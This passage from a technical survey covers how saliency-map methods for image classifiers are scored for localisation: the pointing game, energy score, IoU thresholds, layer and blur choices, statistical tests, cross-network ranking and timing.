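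The highest energy score is only 30.6%, and the highest for objects that cover less than a tenth of the picture is 13.8%. Grad-CAM on one of the transformers scores 14.6% over all objects, which Raatikainen and Rahtu describe as worse than randomly distributed saliency. Their pointing scores are also far below those in the previous section. Grad-CAM on ResNet50 gets 38.0% on COCO, compared with the 57.3% that Fong and colleagues reported. The two protocols must differ in ways that affect the scores, so scores can only be safely compared within each paper.

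### One map, three verdicts

An invented map shows how much the scores can differ. It divides the photograph of the dog and the cup into 25 cells. The dog fills the nine cells in bold, and the cup is in the cell with the 10.

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\ \mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&0&0\\ \mathbf{4}&\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{4}&0&0\\ \mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&0&10\\ 0&0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

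This map counts as a miss in the pointing game because its highest value is on the cup. Its energy score is good, at 76%, because the dog's cells add up to 38 of the map's total of 50. The floor is 9/25, or 36%.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the tester first has to turn the map into a region. The usual way is to keep every cell whose value is at least a share $\tau$ of the maximum:

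$$S_\tau=\{u:\,M(u)\ge\tau\max M\},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S_\tau\cap R|}{|S_\tau\cup R|}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, only the cells with values 6 and 10 remain. One of them is on the dog, which has nine cells, so the union is ten cells and the IoU is 0.10. The same map has now been scored as a miss, a good result and a very bad one. With $\tau=0.4$, the dog's nine cells and the cup remain, and the IoU rises to 0.90.

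The map's zero point also affects some scores. Adding 5 to every cell, which is roughly what the raised baseline of a raw RISE map does, leaves the highest cell on the cup, so the pointing result stays the same. The energy score drops from 76% to 47%, because the empty cells now count. The IoU at $\tau=0.5$ rises from 0.10 to 0.90, because the dog's cells are now above half the maximum. Many testers therefore apply min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value from each map and then divides by the new maximum. They also have to decide how to handle negative values, since the energy score only makes sense as a share if no value is negative.

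Li, Bai and colleagues' *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) uses a score between the energy score and IoU. They also keep the cells above half the maximum, but then divide the kept area on the object by the kept area alone. The invented map scores 1/2. The score doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the object, which fits their view that a good saliency map may highlight only the few features that decided the prediction.

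In Li and colleagues' tests on VOC and COCO, RISE did fairly well in the pointing game but scored lowest of the seven methods on this measure. They suspect that the masked images are too unlike the ones the network was trained on. Unless they removed the raised baseline first, it could be another reason, because their formula takes half the maximum without subtracting the minimum.

To compute box localisation error, the tester draws the tightest box around the kept cells and compares it with the box a person has drawn. A photograph usually counts as correct if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, and the error is the share of photographs that fail. At $\tau=0.2$, the kept cells in the invented map cover the dog, the cup and the cell below the cup. The tightest box around them covers 20 cells, so the IoU is 9/20 = 0.45 and the photograph counts as an error. A box around only the largest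 connected patch would match the dog exactly.

### Choosing the threshold

Thresholds have caused the most trouble in weakly supervised localisation, where a model has to find objects after training only on class labels. Labels are much cheaper to collect than boxes, so researchers train an ordinary classifier, compute a saliency map for the class in the photograph, and draw a box around the bright part. The standard method is CAM.

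CAM maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. Later methods keep the CAM map but change how the classifier is built or trained, so that the map covers more of the object. Hide-and-Seek, for example, hides random patches of the training photographs, which forces the network to recognise dogs by their legs and tails too. Published accuracies rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. In these figures, a photograph counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right.

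In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue that most of this progress was an illusion, partly because papers chose their thresholds differently. The original CAM paper kept pixels above 20% of the maximum, and another used 15%. Others searched for a good value or picked one by looking at a few results. A fixed threshold can also favour maps that are more spread out. At 20% of the maximum, a broad map gives a larger box than a narrow one, even if the narrow map would give an equally good box at a lower threshold.

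Choe and colleagues let every method use its own best threshold. If $B_n$ is the marked box in photograph $n$ and $\mathrm{box}(M_n,\tau)$ is the box from the map, their score is

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_\tau\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(M_n,\tau),B_n\big)\ge 0.5\Big]$$

The score uses one threshold for all photographs, and it ignores whether the classifier got the class right. For datasets with outlines, they use average precision, which needs no single threshold. At each threshold, precision $P$ is the share of kept pixels that lie on an object, and recall $Q$ is the share of object pixels that the map keeps. As the threshold falls from the highest value to the lowest, the score adds up

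$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_l P(\tau_l)\,\big(Q(\tau_l)-Q(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

For the invented map, this gives ½ × 1/9 + 0.9 × 8/9, or about 0.86, which is much closer to its energy score than to its IoU at half the maximum.

The other reason for the apparent progress is that researchers had tuned their methods with different amounts of marked data. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of marked photographs and 30 random settings to try, on three networks and three datasets. The table shows percentages averaged over the networks, with box accuracy in the first two columns and average precision in the last.

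| Choe and colleagues | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the marked photographs | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

On ImageNet, the best later method beats CAM by 0.3 points. Averaged over all three datasets, the largest gain over CAM is 0.2 points. The first row shows the score for a bright spot placed in the middle of every picture, and CAM closes only 23% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score on ImageNet. The last row shows a network trained directly on five to ten marked photographs per class. It beats every method that used the marked photographs only for tuning, although its lead on CUB is large partly because every object there is a bird.

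An extended version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), makes the score less dependent on arbitrary choices. It averages over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and uses the best-matching box instead of the one around the largest patch. It also tests each network at the end of training instead of when it scores best, because localisation accuracy fluctuates a lot early on. Under these rules, all five later methods score below CAM on average over the datasets, by 0.5 to 3.7 points.

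Picking the best threshold for each method makes the comparison fair but all the scores optimistic, because finding that threshold requires the boxes of the test photographs, which someone with only class labels doesn't have. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localisation became significantly worse when they chose the model using only class labels and set the threshold from the image itself. With automatically generated boxes, the results were again comparable to those obtained with hand-drawn boxes.

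For some maps no threshold is good enough. Choe and colleagues use the example of ducks, which people mostly photograph on water. Suppose a map gives the duck's head 0.9, the water 0.5 and the duck's feet 0.3. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. They prove that, if the map shows how likely the class is given each part of the picture, a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background:

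$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}\ge 1$$

The remedy they suggest is to change the training data, for example by adding photographs of water without ducks.

### Why the best pointer can draw the worst box

Zhang and colleagues tested the same methods on both pointing and boxes and got nearly opposite results. The box test used about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labelled with its dominant object. They set the threshold at $\alpha$ times the map's mean value, and used separate photographs to choose the best $\alpha$ between 0 and 10 for each method. The next table lists the box errors beside the pointing scores for GoogLeNet on VOC07.

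| Zhang and colleagues, GoogLeNet | Pointing score (%) | Box error (%) | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 41.6 | 5.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 41.6 | 4.5 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 57.8 | 1.0 |

The contrastive map has the best pointing score, but its box error is 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain form of the same method. Among the four best pointing scores, a higher score goes with a higher box error.

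Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. A furry flank could belong to many animals, so subtracting the "not dog" map may largely cancel it out and leave the face. This helps in the pointing game, because the peak is less likely to land on another object, but hurts when the tester draws a box, because the box has to cover the whole dog.

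A map that highlights only part of an object can score poorly on IoU. If the predicted box lies entirely inside the marked one, the IoU is the ratio of their areas, so the predicted box must cover at least half of the marked one to pass. For example, a dog might have a 150-by-150-pixel box and a head 70 pixels wide and 70 high. A map that highlights exactly the head is a sure hit in the pointing game, but its box has an IoU of 4,900/22,500, or 0.22. A square box would have to be about 106 pixels on each side to pass. The best $\alpha$ for the contrastive map was 0, the lowest value allowed, so the map did best with the largest box it could produce, as one would expect if it covers too little.

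The centred blob of Choe and colleagues was right on 52.5% of ImageNet photographs, an error of 47.5%. The two protocols aren't identical, but the results suggest that CAM, LRP and the contrastive map did no better in Zhang and colleagues' box test than a well-chosen box in the middle of every picture. The pointing scores come from different photographs and a retrained output layer, so the choice of score may not explain the whole reversal.

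### Perfect peaks and scattered saliency

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a preprint from August 2026, compares pointing and energy scores on newer networks. Its 13 saliency methods are:

- six that use gradients, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad
- Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++
- two that follow the attention inside a transformer, which it could run on only one network
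- occlusion, RISE and LIME

The eight networks are ResNet-50, the original vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six later designs that change the transformer's attention or combine it with convolutions. All are tested on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S. The maps are for the class the network predicts, whereas the standard pointing game uses the class in the label. Before scoring, the benchmark takes the absolute value of every map and applies min-max scaling. The scaling removes raised baselines, but taking the absolute value makes evidence against a class count as evidence for it. Besides localisation, the benchmark measures faithfulness, stability, concentration and computing time. All results come from a single run with one random seed, so they don't show how much scores would vary for methods that use random sampling.

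Many pointing game scores are close to the maximum. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that can run on it score at least 0.92. Across all networks, five combinations of method and network reach 1.00, while their energy scores lie between 0.50 and 0.60. The last two columns of the table give the published scores rescaled as in the previous section, with floors of 0.59 for the pointing game and 0.18 for the energy score.

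| Method and network | Pointing score | Energy score | Pointing, rescaled | Energy, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% | 51% |
| Grad-CAM, MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 100% | 45% |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 100% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM++, MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 100% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM++, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 39% |
| VarGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 95% | 49% |
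| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 93% | 34% |
| Gradient, ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 56% | 32% |

The last three rows show differences that the pointing game misses when scores are near its maximum. VarGrad is a version of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. The two methods' pointing scores differ by only 0.01, but VarGrad puts 58% of its saliency on the object and SmoothGrad puts 46%. Compared with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad's averaging moves the peak onto the object in many more photographs but hardly changes the energy score.

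The drop from 1.00 to about 0.5 has two causes, because the benchmark changes both the score and the target. It checks whether the peak falls inside a box, but measures the energy inside the object's exact outline. On average the boxes cover 59% of the picture and the outlines 18%, so the objects fill less than a third of their boxes. This seems low, and may be partly due to boxes that enclose several separate objects. A map that filled the box evenly would always score a hit, but only about a third of its saliency would be on the object. Computing the energy inside the boxes as well, or checking the peaks against the outlines, would separate the two effects.

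Coarse maps also have a lower maximum energy score. On several of these networks, Grad-CAM starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide in the enlarged map. Such a map can't follow the outline of a dog's legs, so some saliency will fall outside it even if all the evidence came from the dog.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* concludes that Grad-CAM's lead under the pointing game is largely an artefact of the score, because VarGrad matches or beats it on five of the eight networks when measured by energy. The preprint's results only partly support this, since VarGrad already matches or beats Grad-CAM on four networks in the pointing game. The energy score changes the result on only one more, MobileViT-v2, where Grad-CAM's lead of 1.00 to 0.90 becomes a tie. The stronger finding is that none of the six methods scored by energy puts more than 60% of its saliency on the object, however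 good its pointing score. The preprint gives no energy scores for the other seven methods, which include RISE, LIME and occlusion.

### Which score for which question

The pointing game is the right test for someone who needs only one location from the map, for example to decide where to crop a photograph or which object to zoom in on. If most methods score above 90%, though, the test is too easy to show which is best, and the tester should switch to smaller objects or exact outlines.

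The energy score measures how much of the heat map's colour lies on the object, which people need to know if they will look at the whole map. It should be reported with the average area of the marked regions as its floor, and with a note on how the tester treated negative values and baselines. Outlines are better targets than boxes for this score because, with a box, colour on the background in its corners also counts.

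IoU and box error are useful for cutting out the object or drawing a box around it. The threshold should come from a separate set of photographs with marked boxes, since the user won't have boxes for new photographs. If the threshold hasn't been chosen yet, average precision compares the maps over all thresholds. These scores are a poor choice when a map only has to show the features that mattered most, because they penalise a map that correctly highlights a dog's face and leaves out its body.

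Reporting two scores takes little extra work once the maps exist, and differences between them help to show what is wrong with a map. A hit with a low energy score suggests diffuse saliency, as in the "person" map. If the energy score is high but the IoU is low at every threshold, the map probably covers only part of the object. A high energy score with a miss often means that one stray point outside the object is brighter than any point on it, which a little smoothing may fix.

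## Making the comparison fair: layers, smoothing, models and sampling error

Most of the comparisons so far put a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer next to a gradient map from the input pixels. The maps differ in method, but also in depth, resolution and smoothness, any of which can change a localisation score by several points. A fair comparison either keeps depth, resolution and smoothing the same for every method or allows the same range of settings for each.

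### The layer a map comes from

Any layer splits a network into two parts, $f=h\circ g$. The lower part $g$ turns the photograph into activations, and the upper part $h$ turns the activations into the "dog" score. A saliency method that treats the activations as its input explains only $h$. Grad-CAM normally does this at a late layer, so $g$ contains almost the whole network, while a gradient map of the pixels covers all of $f$. Late activations already respond to parts of objects, such as dogs' faces, which makes localisation easier for Grad-CAM.

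Rebuffi and colleagues ran the pointing game on VOC07 at several depths and reported each method's best layer. The table lists those scores beside Fong and colleagues' scores for the methods in their standard form. Block 4 is the last of ResNet50's four blocks of layers.

| Pointing score (%) | ResNet50, standard | ResNet50, best layer | VGG16, standard | VGG16, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
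| Gradient | 72.3 | 83.9 (block 2) | 76.3 | 86.6 (last) |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.2 | 82.3 (block 3) | 75.9 | 75.8 (input) |
| Excitation Backprop | 84.4 | 84.5 (block 4) | 77.1 | 77.5 (last) |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 90.7 | 90.7 (block 3) | 79.9 | 82.1 (last) |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 90.3 (block 4) | 86.6 | 86.6 (last) |
| Linear approximation | – | 90.2 (block 4) | – | 86.4 (last) |

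On ResNet50, taking the gradient at its best layer cuts Grad-CAM's lead from 18 points to 6. On VGG16 the lead disappears, but that result needs some caution. The 86.6% comes from the end of the network, where Rebuffi and colleagues describe the gradient maps as poor, and on the difficult subset the gradient's best score is still 7.6 points below Grad-CAM's.

Grad-CAM gains nothing in the table because its standard layer was already its best. It performs poorly at earlier layers because it averages each gradient over the whole picture, so every position gets the same weights. If an early feature map responds to the fur of both dogs and cats, those weights can't separate the two animals. Linear approximation can separate them because it doesn't average the gradients. At the end of ResNet50, the gradient is the same at every position, and the two methods differ only in whether they drop negative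 values. Their maps should have the same peak there, which explains the nearly identical scores.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) compared eleven methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. It used grids of four photographs and measured the share of positive saliency that fell in the photograph showing the class being explained. At the input, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient (another name for linear approximation) put positive saliency outside that photograph almost as often as inside it. At the final layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of the apparent difference between these families of methods therefore comes from the layer used.

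Some methods do not catch up, such as the plain gradient, which stays noisy at the final layer of VGG11, and RISE, which localises poorly at every layer. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), finds the same general trend on seven convolutional networks, except that LRP can score well at every depth. LRP's score depends heavily on a setting $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in the backward pass. The maps localise poorly when $\gamma$ is 0.01 or less, especially at the input, but well at larger values, probably because the backward pass then keeps the signs it had at the final layer. The maps made with larger values have pixel-level detail, but the region they highlight depends mostly on the last layers.

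A fair comparison should use the same layer for every method or report scores at several layers. If a method's lead disappears when the other methods use the same layer, the lead came from the choice of layer. The highest-scoring layer isn't necessarily the right one to use, though. If that is the final layer, the map leaves most of the network unexplained.

Even "Grad-CAM at the last layer" is an incomplete description. *Does Explainability Transfer?* measured how much Grad-CAM maps change when the input changes slightly, and got 1.94 on ViT-B/16 with one implementation and 0.27 with another. The preprint attributes the difference to the software and the exact layer.

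### Blurring, signs and enlargement

Blurring a map after computing it can improve its localisation as much as moving to another layer. Rao and colleagues blurred the input-layer maps of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient with Gaussian kernels of different widths. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with the widest kernel localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer.

The paper shows the localisation scores only as box plots, but it gives exact figures for how closely the blurred methods agree with Grad-CAM. The next table lists the rank correlation between each blurred method's localisation scores and Grad-CAM's. A value near 1 means that the two methods do well and badly on the same grids.

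| Correlation with final-layer Grad-CAM | No blur | 17 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Blurring works partly because neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, which leaves the net contribution of each area. But it barely helps Input×Gradient on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation layers were the cause, because they centre and rescale activations and so scramble the signs of the contributions. When they added these layers to VGG11, more blur brought no systematic improvement there either. A blur that is fair to two methods on one network can therefore favour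 one of them on another.

The blur's width needs a definition, because the 129-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels and the blur is about 76 pixels wide at half its height. The order of the steps also matters. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) gives its full procedure, which is to take absolute values, blur the map to a width of 4 millimetres at half height, then scale it and cap it at the 99th percentile. Because the absolute values come first, a +5 and a neighbouring −5 both stay strong, whereas blurring first would cancel them. The cap is harmless for the energy-type score used in that work, but in the pointing game it would leave the top 1% of the map tied for the highest value.

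The energy score depends on how the tester handles negative values. Suppose a map has +30 and −10 on the dog, −20 on the cup and +10 on the floor. If the tester keeps only positive values, the score is 30/40, or 75%. Taking absolute values gives 40/70, or 57%, because the cup's evidence against "dog" now counts as misplaced saliency. Using the signed values gives 20/10, or 200%, which is meaningless as a share.

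Benchmarks handle negative attribution values differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes absolute values, while *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only positive ones; its stated reason is that CAM methods produce only positive values. The choice can affect a method's score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a pattern that controls the model's output and checks whether the maps highlight it. All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset.

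The rule for combining colour or feature channels also affects the score. At the same block of ResNet50, Rebuffi and colleagues' gradient maps scored 83.9% in the pointing game using the largest absolute value across channels, and 80.0% using the sum. The tester should pick the rule that matches the claim, using positive values for evidence in favour of the class or absolute values for any influence, and check whether the ranking stays the same under the other rule.

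Maps from late layers also have to be enlarged. Copying each cell's value in a 7-by-7 map to a block of 32 by 32 pixels creates a 1,024-way tie for the peak. Bilinear interpolation, the usual alternative, blends neighbouring cells and avoids most ties, but it spreads saliency up to 16 pixels beyond the cell's edge and adds blurring that unprocessed pixel maps don't get. One way to check for an unfair advantage is to average every map down to the coarsest grid in the comparison and rescore them.

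Some maps are empty or completely flat. In a separate run of *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM++ returned constant maps for 78 of 100 photographs on MaxViT-S. When pixels tie for the maximum, common software returns the first one, so it places a flat map's peak at the top-left corner. The tester should count these failures separately, and shouldn't drop them for one method only.

### The class the map explains

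Explaining the predicted class instead of the labelled one can lower the localisation score when the network misclassifies an image. If the marked region is a dog and the network predicts "cup", a map that correctly highlights the cup counts as a miss. A less accurate network will therefore tend to score lower with every saliency method.

When comparing methods on one network, either rule can work as long as all methods follow it. A comparison of networks should use photographs that every network classifies correctly, or report the correct and incorrect cases separately. Rao and colleagues kept only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. This makes the test cleaner, but its results are less informative about the uncertain predictions people may most want explained.

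A wrong class also affects some methods more than others. On VGG16, Rebuffi and colleagues compared each photograph's map for the highest-scoring class with its map for the lowest-scoring one. The correlation was close to 0 for contrastive Excitation Backprop but close to 1 for guided backpropagation and plain Excitation Backprop, so the choice of class hardly changes the maps from those two methods. If a method drops several places in the ranking on misclassified photographs, the choice of class is probably the reason.

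The tester also has to choose between the raw class score and the probability computed from it. If $f_c$ is the raw score for class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The gradient of the "dog" probability depends on the scores of all the other classes too, so a cup in the image can appear in the "dog" map because "cup" is a competing answer. All the methods being compared should therefore explain the same quantity.

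### How much of a difference is luck

A test set is a sample, and another set of photographs would give a slightly different score. If a method has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. Smaller tests are less precise. On the 300 video clips used to test READ, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. READ's lowest score, 53.3%, is therefore barely more than one standard error above chance.

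Class means can be less precise than the total number of trials suggests. With 200 dog trials and 20 cup trials, and an accuracy of 80% on each class, the pooled accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 points. The class mean has a standard error of 4.7 points, because the 20 cup trials make up half the score. Trials from the same photograph also aren't independent. A bootstrap handles both problems. The tester draws whole photographs at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the score varies.

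When two methods run on the same photographs, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Both will usually hit a dog that fills the frame, and both may miss a tiny cup. Only the photographs on which they disagree show which method is better. Suppose method A hits $b$ photographs that B misses, and B hits $c$ that A misses. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses

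$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose A scores 92% and B scores 90% on 1,000 photographs. An unpaired test gives a $p$-value of about 0.12, so the difference could easily be luck. If A alone succeeds on 30 photographs and B alone succeeds on 10, the paired test gives $z=3.2$ and a $p$-value of about 0.002. If the split is 90 to 70, $z$ is only 1.6. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a table of accuracies can't show whether the difference is reliable. For energy scores, the tester can subtract one method's score from the other's on each photograph and compute the standard error of those differences.

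Comparing many pairs of methods produces false discoveries. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, so a 5% threshold would flag about four pairs on average even if all the methods were equally good. Tuning on the test photographs causes a similar problem. If someone tries 30 equally good settings and each score has an independent error of 0.95 points, the best one will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Settings tested on the same photographs have correlated errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still be larger than a new method's lead over an old one.

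The tester should choose settings such as layers, blur widths and LRP's $\gamma$ on photographs not used for scoring, with the same number of tries for every method. Rebuffi and colleagues mention no separate set for choosing the best layers, so their scores for those layers may be slightly too high. A common sign of unfair tuning is a comparison between a new method at its best setting and older methods at their defaults.

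Methods such as RISE, LIME and SmoothGrad also use random numbers, so a second run on the same photographs gives different maps. When each photograph gets new random numbers, their effect on the score largely averages out over a big test set. But if RISE uses the same masks for every photograph, the choice of masks affects every map, and adding photographs won't average that effect out. Repeating the test with, say, five seeds shows how much the score varies. It also shows how much the map for a single photograph varies, which matters to someone who will look at only one map.

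### Whether a ranking carries over to another network

Using more photographs and seeds makes a result more precise only for the network tested. *Does Explainability Transfer?* ranked the methods by pointing score on each of its eight networks and computed the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1, and shuffled rankings gave 0.00 ± 0.06. A ranking from one network is therefore only a weak guide to the ranking on another.

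Grad-CAM changes the most, scoring 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 for random pointing. It scores 0.70 on the smaller EfficientViT-B1. Its energy score on EfficientViT-B2 is also low, with only 27% of its saliency on the object, compared with 18% for an even map.

The EfficientViT models use linear attention, which combines information from different parts of a picture with less computation than standard attention. According to the preprint, this mixing makes every position in the final feature map depend on the whole picture, so the activations become too even for Grad-CAM to locate the object. Over 20 photographs, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). This fits the explanation but doesn't establish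 it, since the sample is small and the two networks differ in other ways.

The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. The preprint notes that its results can't separate the effect of size from that of design, so it makes claims only about the direction of the failures. For example, the gap between 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViT models may be partly due to size. A cleaner test would compare networks of equal size and similar training that differ only in their attention.

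The low correlations can also hide a good deal of agreement. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is just 0.17, but it rises to about 0.87 when recalculated from the published scores without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The other nine methods rank in much the same order on these two networks, so someone choosing between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient could have relied on the ResNet-50 result. Other pairs of networks agree less well, even without the two Grad-CAM variants.

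To test for differences that hold across networks, the preprint treats each network as one observation and compares the methods' average ranks. With $k$ methods and $N$ networks, the Nemenyi test treats two methods as different only if their average ranks differ by more than

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ is about 3.22 for eleven methods at the 5% level. With eight networks this comes to 5.34 places out of eleven. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, 2.94, and the test separates it only from the plain gradient and Input×Gradient. Grad-CAM is first or joint first on five of the eight networks, but its results on the EfficientViT models pull its average down. Resolving a difference of one place would take more than 200 networks, so for most users it is more practical to run the comparison on the network they intend to explain.

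### What a comparison must report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for stating them. A localisation comparison needs at least the following:

- the network, its accuracy on the test photographs, and the saliency software with all settings, including any baseline image
- the layer, the map's original size and the method of enlargement
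- the order of the processing steps, the width of any blur, and the rules for negative values, ties and empty maps
- the class explained, and whether the maps explain its raw score or its probability
- the settings tuned for each method, the number of tries, and the photographs used for tuning
- the number of photographs and trials, the chance floor, and a standard error for each score
- paired differences between the leading methods, and the number of pairs tested
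- the number of random seeds and the spread between them
- separate results for each network, as well as any average

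## Measuring speed and weighing it against accuracy

A figure such as "13 seconds a map" depends on both the amount of computation a saliency method needs and the speed of the computer and program used. Anyone who wants to run the method on another machine needs to know these separately, so it helps to count the passes through the network before timing anything.

### Counting passes

The number of passes depends only on the method and its settings. The table gives typical numbers for one map of a 224-pixel photograph. The occlusion row assumes a 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time. Sobol attribution is a black-box method described below.

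| Method | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | last convolutional layer | 1 | part of 1 |
| Excitation Backprop | intermediate layer | 1 | part of 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 samples | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion | 27 by 27 positions | 730 | 0 |
| Sobol attribution | 11-by-11 masks | 3,936 | 0 |
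| RISE | 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 steps for each of 6 areas | 9,600 | 9,600 |

A backward pass for a saliency map takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Training needs gradients for both the activations and the weights, but a map needs only the activation gradients, so the software can skip the weight gradients. Zhang and colleagues put the backward pass of Excitation Backprop at about twice the computation of an ordinary one per layer, though they stop it partway down the network. If forward and backward passes count equally, a gradient map takes 2 passes and an extremal perturbation takes 19,200.

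Small changes in settings can change these numbers a lot. Halving the step of the occlusion patch roughly quadruples the number of positions. For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues used four mask areas instead of six, which saved a third of the passes.

The number of passes also depends on how many classes need a map. A forward pass returns a score for every class, so RISE can use the same 8,000 masked images to make all the maps. The gradient method needs a new backward pass for each class, and extremal perturbations need a whole new search. For the 80 classes of COCO, RISE still takes about 100 times as many passes as the gradient method, down from 4,000 times for a single class.

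### What the clock adds

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) timed ten methods on ResNet50 using one Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics processor (GPU). RISE took 13.19 seconds for its 8,000 passes, and Sobol attribution took 6.38 seconds for 3,936. Both come to about 1.6 milliseconds per pass, so for these two methods the time is almost proportional to the number of passes.

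It fails for the gradient, which took 31 milliseconds for two passes, or about 15 milliseconds each. The main reason is probably batching. A GPU does many calculations at once, and a single photograph leaves most of it idle. No mask in RISE depends on the result of another, so RISE can send many masked images through the network together, 64 at a time in this test. RISE made 4,000 times as many passes as the gradient but took only about 425 times as long.

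Extremal perturbations can't use batching in the same way because each step of the search starts from the mask the previous step produced. So 1,600 steps have to run one after another, although the different areas can run side by side. The method took 26.48 seconds per map.

Memory limits batch size. If a method needs only a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. If it also needs a backward pass, the software has to keep them all for that pass. Running Integrated Gradients with 50 steps in one batch therefore requires storing the activations of 50 images, and on a small GPU the tester may have to split the batch, which takes longer.

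Sometimes a method's measured speed depends more on the software than on the method itself. For example, LRP needs one forward pass and one backward sweep, so its pass count is close to that of the gradient. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2016, its inventors' software ran only on ordinary processors, and a map for VGG16 could take 30 seconds. The COCO test needed about 116,000 maps, which at that speed would take over 950 hours on one machine. They therefore left LRP out for VGG16, which explains the gaps in their results. At 40 milliseconds a map, the time Fel and colleagues later measured for contrastive Excitation Backprop, the same job would take 77 minutes.

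*Does Explainability Transfer?* gives more recent timings, averaged over the networks in the study. The fastest method took 20.9 milliseconds per map and the slowest, occlusion, took 11 seconds. Most of the gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods took between 20 and 40 milliseconds, and Integrated Gradients took 480 milliseconds. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, took 57 milliseconds, which supports the view that the old LRP figure was due to the software.

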